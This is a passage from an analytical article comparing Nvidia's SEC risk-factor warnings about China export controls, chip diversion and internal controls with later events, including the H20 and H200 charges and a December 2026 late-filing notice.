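In FY2026 Nvidia kept the warning about the Action Plan but added that US controls had already shut it out, so the plan would matter only if Nvidia could return. It also reported that the Chinese government had publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia attributed this to proposals in Congress to mandate features in its chips, so a bill meant to stop chips from reaching China had given Chinese officials a reason to distrust chips that Nvidia could legally sell there. Nvidia said it had replied that the H20 had no such vulnerabilities.

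The wording on purchases changed most. In FY2025 Nvidia wrote that the Chinese government "may also encourage" customers to buy from Chinese competitors. In FY2026 it wrote that the government had done so, and had discouraged them from "purchasing, importing, or using" Nvidia's data center products, including those designed to comply with US rules. This makes it harder to accept the same risk factor's claim that US export controls alone caused Nvidia's foreclosure. Those controls ended license-free H20 sales in April 2025, but Chinese policy probably helps explain why sales stayed so low after August.

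### Whether the controls strengthen Nvidia's rivals

Nvidia would gain from looser rules, so it has an interest in claiming that export controls help its competitors. The claim has two parts, that Chinese chipmakers have gained customers at home and that this makes them stronger worldwide.

There is good evidence that Nvidia has lost market share in China. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that its share had fallen from almost 95% to 50% in about four years, and he later put it at zero. These are his own round numbers, but the H20 results also indicate a decline. Chinese companies have continued to build AI data centers, and at least some of the chips now come from Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

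The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training. TechNode (2026) reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* that by December 2026 Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Running a model is easier than training one, so this does not show that Huawei has caught up. But other developers can now use DeepSeek's code, and Nvidia says its rivals' ecosystems grow in this way.

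In FY2026 Nvidia also warned that US restrictions on supporting Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen would hurt the company. Developers worldwide use these models, and if the models run best on Huawei's chips, Huawei gains a way to reach customers outside China.

Supporters of the controls can accept all of this. BIS introduced the controls in 2022 to limit China's use of advanced chips for military modernization, weapons development and surveillance. Huawei's gains in sales are compatible with that aim if China as a whole ends up with less computing power than it would have had with Nvidia's chips. So the main question is whether Huawei can make enough chips to fill the gap.

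So far, Huawei seems unable to make enough AI chips to meet demand. Separate US controls restrict China's access to chipmaking machinery and advanced memory, which limits how many it can produce. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that he expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 that year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI attributed the gap to chips rather than energy, which China has in abundance. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

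Comparing two sites doesn't show how the two countries compare, since China may spread its chips over more locations. Still, the estimate fits what Chinese developers have said. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period. Guaranteed demand gives Huawei money for research and its suppliers a reason to expand, so a shortage in 2026 may not last. But some of this would have happened anyway. China was promoting domestic chips well before 2022, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training AI in 2019. Selling China more Nvidia chips would probably have slowed the shift to domestic ones without ending it, because Beijing wants to depend less on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

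There is little public evidence for the worldwide part of the claim. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% in a year, and its data center revenue grew 110%. The number of developers using CUDA and its other tools rose from 4.7 million in the FY2024 10-K to 5.9 million in the FY2025 one. Strong demand for AI chips could hide a gradual loss of customers, so these figures do not rule out the harm Nvidia describes. But in its FY2025 and FY2026 risk factors, Nvidia did not identify any customer that had designed out its chips or estimate the sales it had lost that way.

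## How the warnings compare with what happened

A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main antifraud rule, prohibits statements that are misleading because they leave out a material fact. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate this part of the rule, so shareholders must point to a statement, such as a risk factor, that the omission made misleading. They must also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result.

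### The law on hypothetical risks

Two of the main decisions come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, where Nvidia is based, and eight other western states.

In 2018 Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its most recent 10-K that a security failure could harm it. In its next two 10-Qs, Alphabet reported no material changes to its risk factors and did not mention the flaw. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over those 10-Qs. A company can therefore be sued for telling investors that an old warning is still up to date.

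The court went further in the Facebook case in 2023. Facebook had warned in a 10-K filed in early 2017 that improper access to user data could harm its business, but it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained some. Facebook argued that the harm to its business was hypothetical then, because the scandal didn't break until 2018. A majority of the judges held that the warning could still mislead, since it presented the improper access itself as hypothetical.

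The opposing argument is that risk factors are about the future. Investors read them to learn what could go wrong, and a warning that a factory may burn down does not imply that no factory ever has. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, took roughly this view in a 2015 case against the restaurant company Yum! Brands. A strict rule could also lead companies to list every past incident, however small, which would make long risk factors even longer.

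The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore still binds federal courts in California, but there is no national rule. Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume the shareholders' allegations are true, so they did not establish that either company committed fraud.

### The August 2022 license requirement

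In its FY2022 10-K, filed in March 2022, Nvidia warned only of possible restrictions on AI products. That August, the government notified Nvidia of a license requirement for the A100 and H100. Nvidia disclosed the requirement five days later in a Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between quarterly and annual reports.

The 8-K was much more specific than the warning. Nvidia named both chips and the countries affected, and said the government's reason was that the chips might go to military users. It also said the requirement might delay the H100's development. Two days before the notice, Nvidia had forecast $5.9 billion in revenue for the quarter. The roughly $400 million of sales at risk was about 7% of that.

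No public evidence shows that Nvidia knew in March what the government would do in August, so its conditional wording was accurate when it filed. Nvidia could have been more specific, because the A100 had been on sale since 2020, but the amount at stake depended on limits that BIS had not yet set. Even the 8-K was too pessimistic about the quarter. Nvidia reported in November that sales of alternative products to China had largely offset the loss.

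### The H20 and H200

By the time Nvidia filed its FY2025 10-K on February 26, 2025, the threat to the H20 was public. Bloomberg had reported four weeks earlier that Trump administration officials were discussing restrictions on the chip, and the leaders of the House select committee on China had asked the White House to consider them.

In the filing, Nvidia repeated its warning that a rule change could leave it with unsellable inventory and no replacement product. Both happened after the U.S. government imposed a license requirement on the H20 on April 9, six weeks after the filing. Nvidia had predicted the kind of harm accurately, but it did not name the H20 in the filing or say how much H20 inventory it held, so investors could not have predicted a charge of $4.5 billion.

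The outcome was uncertain up to April 9 itself, when NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20. Nvidia disclosed the requirement on April 15, a day after officials told it that the restriction would last indefinitely. The 10-K was out of date for the six days before that disclosure. Nvidia had cautioned in the filing that its forward-looking statements held "only as of the date of this filing" and that it would update them only if the law required.

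The H200 followed a similar course a year later. In its FY2026 10-K, included in the *2026 Annual Report*, Nvidia said it did not yet know whether China would allow the chip in. In its 10-Q of August 26, 2026, it reported that the Chinese government had restricted sales and that Nvidia had shipped only a fraction of what its licenses allowed. It took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 inventory and purchase commitments. It also said it had been unable to pass any of the 25% tariff on to customers, a risk it had listed in February.

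Nvidia still wrote in August that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center compute market, and that H200 shipments there had made up less than 1% of data center revenue in the latest quarter. In the next quarter, Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper data center products to China, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H200, so most of these were presumably licensed H200s. These shipments were only about 2% of data center revenue, but they make "effectively foreclosed" harder to defend as a description of the market in October.

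### Compliance and diversion

Nvidia's warnings about compliance are harder to check because they concern conduct that the company may not know about or may dispute. In its FY2026 10-K, Nvidia repeated its FY2022 warning that employees, contractors or partners might break the law or its own policies. It also treated diversion of its chips as a risk.

Some diversion had already happened by then. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case. The case involved at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that the defendants had exported or tried to export. The prosecutors did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing. Jensen Huang had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion.

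In its 10-Q of May 20, 2026, Nvidia wrote that it had helped authorities "regarding attempted diversion". It said it did not physically control its products after a sale and had to rely partly on the compliance programs of customers and partners. It warned that reports of diversion could hurt its business and reputation, "even when unsubstantiated and untrue". It said the same of "incorrect allegations", such as claims that it followed the letter of the rules but not their spirit, or that legitimate business was exploiting loopholes. Nvidia repeated the passage in August.

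Nvidia did not identify which reports or allegations it meant. The phrase "even when" allows that some reports of diversion could be true, but an investor reading the paragraph quickly could conclude that Nvidia was denying all of them. The word "attempted" may also suggest that the attempts failed.

The paragraph is also partly about the present, so the safe harbor for forward-looking statements may not cover its claim that an existing allegation is incorrect. Nvidia could argue that the claim is only its opinion, but in *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine its basis. Whether that applies here depends on what Nvidia knew in May and August.

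Nvidia has more control over where its chips go before a sale than after one. *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half* (Wang, 2026) described July reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the company had created a new internal list of approved buyers to keep its chips from reaching China through other countries. If the reports are right, Nvidia had decided by then that its earlier checks on buyers were not strict enough.

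### The case against a Nvidia manager in Taiwan

Taiwanese authorities detained an Nvidia manager in July 2026 and indicted him in August for forgery and breach of trust. Prosecutors allege that he was the central figure in a network that sent 74 servers with Nvidia chips to China (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia pressed Taiwan over indicted manager*). Authorities seized another 56. Prosecutors say he helped win Nvidia's approval to sell all 130 to a buyer without enough data center space for them, and hid that the money came from a Chinese entity. He faces up to five years in prison.

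Nvidia said it had investigated thoroughly and "found no indication that our employee knew of the alleged diversion effort". Constantin also cited a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had told Taiwanese political officials it disagreed with the charges. The officials replied that they had no role in the case.

The indictment was public by August 24, when Dent (2026) covered it in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*. Two days later, Nvidia filed a 10-Q with a sentence that was not in its May 10-Q. It wrote that complex US export rules "have already" led to inquiries and investigations by foreign governments into sales of its products, and that these could burden its employees and customers.

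Nvidia used the word "already", so it did not present foreign investigations as purely hypothetical. But it did not mention Taiwan or the indictment in that sentence, and it blamed the complexity of US rules. A reader who did not follow the news would not have learned that prosecutors had charged an Nvidia manager. Nvidia might reply that the case was already public and that it believed the charges were wrong.

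### The late-filing notice of December 4, 2026

Nvidia usually files its 10-Q on the day it reports its results, but it did not do so when it reported October-quarter results on November 17. On December 1, chief financial officer Colette Kress said she still expected to meet the filing deadline. On December 4, the day of the deadline, Nvidia notified the SEC that the report would be late because it had found material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that a material error in the accounts could go undetected.

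Nvidia said in a notice that senior managers had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported relationships as company policies required. It also said that the outcomes of earlier reports about a former executive had not reached the right people, and that its policy did not specify when staff had to escalate such reports. *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"* (Bomey, 2026) quotes the notice on all of these points.

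Nvidia's independent directors opened an investigation on November 8 and hired outside lawyers to run it. They are examining whether Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, broke US law or company policy. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, the investigation also covers possible breaches of export control rules and the ties between the former head of Nvidia's worldwide field operations and a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro Computer. Huang resigned as chief executive in November and later returned.

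Nvidia disclosed two further reviews in the notice. It is checking whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules, and whether they affect its accounts. It is also re-evaluating its disclosures after that week's congressional hearings. Nvidia did not say which shipments it is checking. Second Order by TKN noted that customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $30.3 billion of the quarter's revenue, but that figure measures Nvidia's business with them, not the shipments under review.

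#### What Nvidia withdrew

Nvidia said that investors should no longer rely on its earlier conclusions about its controls. This affects only some parts of its filings.

| Part of the filings | Position after December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Management's conclusion that financial-reporting controls were effective on January 25, 2026 (FY2026 10-K) | Nvidia withdrew it |
| PwC's audit opinion on those controls (FY2026 10-K) | Investors should no longer rely on it |
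| Conclusions about controls in the May and August 2026 10-Qs | Nvidia withdrew them |
| Published financial statements | Still stand; Nvidia said the weaknesses caused no misstatement |
| Risk factors | Still stand; Nvidia is re-evaluating its disclosures |

A company can have weak controls and correct accounts. The last time Nvidia is known to have missed a 10-Q deadline was in 2006. A review of its stock-option grants that year led it to restate three years of accounts, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). Nvidia has not announced a restatement this time, but the review of shipments in Taiwan is not finished.

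#### Admissions, investigations and allegations

Nvidia has admitted the failures to report relationships and escalate complaints. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said that he had not disclosed his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive to the board. He also acknowledged that Nvidia's chips had been smuggled to China, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). This acknowledgment clearly differs from his May 2025 statement and goes further than "attempted diversion". But Nvidia has not admitted breaking export rules, and Huang's acknowledgment is not an admission that the company helped the smugglers.

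Investigators are examining, among other questions, whether anyone at Nvidia broke those rules. MarketWatch also cited reports that the SEC is looking into Nvidia's accounting and that the Justice Department has subpoenaed the company in an investigation of chip smuggling. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that prosecutors suspect the recipient.

The claims about Megaspeed remain allegations. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese customers evade export controls. Constantin wrote that Nvidia's general counsel called a Commerce official about the investigation and that the investigation was later paused, but did not establish that the call led to the pause. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said he did not believe the company had diverted chips to China, according to a summary of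 his testimony published with EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026). The US government has also alleged that a co-founder of Super Micro was involved in smuggling chips.

#### The FY2026 warnings after the notice

Nvidia's warning about violations of its company policies is the one most vulnerable to the reasoning in the Facebook case. In its FY2026 10-K, Nvidia said such violations might happen. It has now withdrawn its conclusion that its controls were effective on January 25, 2026. That date was a month before it filed the 10-K, which suggests that at least some of the failures came before the filing. Shareholders could argue that Nvidia described violations as possible when they had already occurred.

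Nvidia could reasonably answer that the warning is about policies meant to ensure compliance with the law, which may not include rules on reporting relationships. Investors also know that some employees of a large company will break its rules. Shareholders would have to show that Nvidia knew or was reckless, which is harder if the people who knew had not told the board.

The case is weaker on export controls, because nobody has established that Nvidia violated them. If the investigation finds that it did, it will matter who at the company knew, and whether they knew before Nvidia filed its 10-K on February 25, 2026, or its 10-Qs on May 20 and August 26. Nvidia's description of some allegations as "incorrect" will look more credible than it does now if the investigation finds no violation.

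Nvidia said it intended to file the delayed 10-Q by December 9, the end of the five-day extension that SEC rules allow. It had not filed by December 7, so it is not yet known how it will rewrite its risk factors. Nvidia did list possible fines or penalties for any export violation as a risk in the late-filing notice, according to Second Order by TKN.
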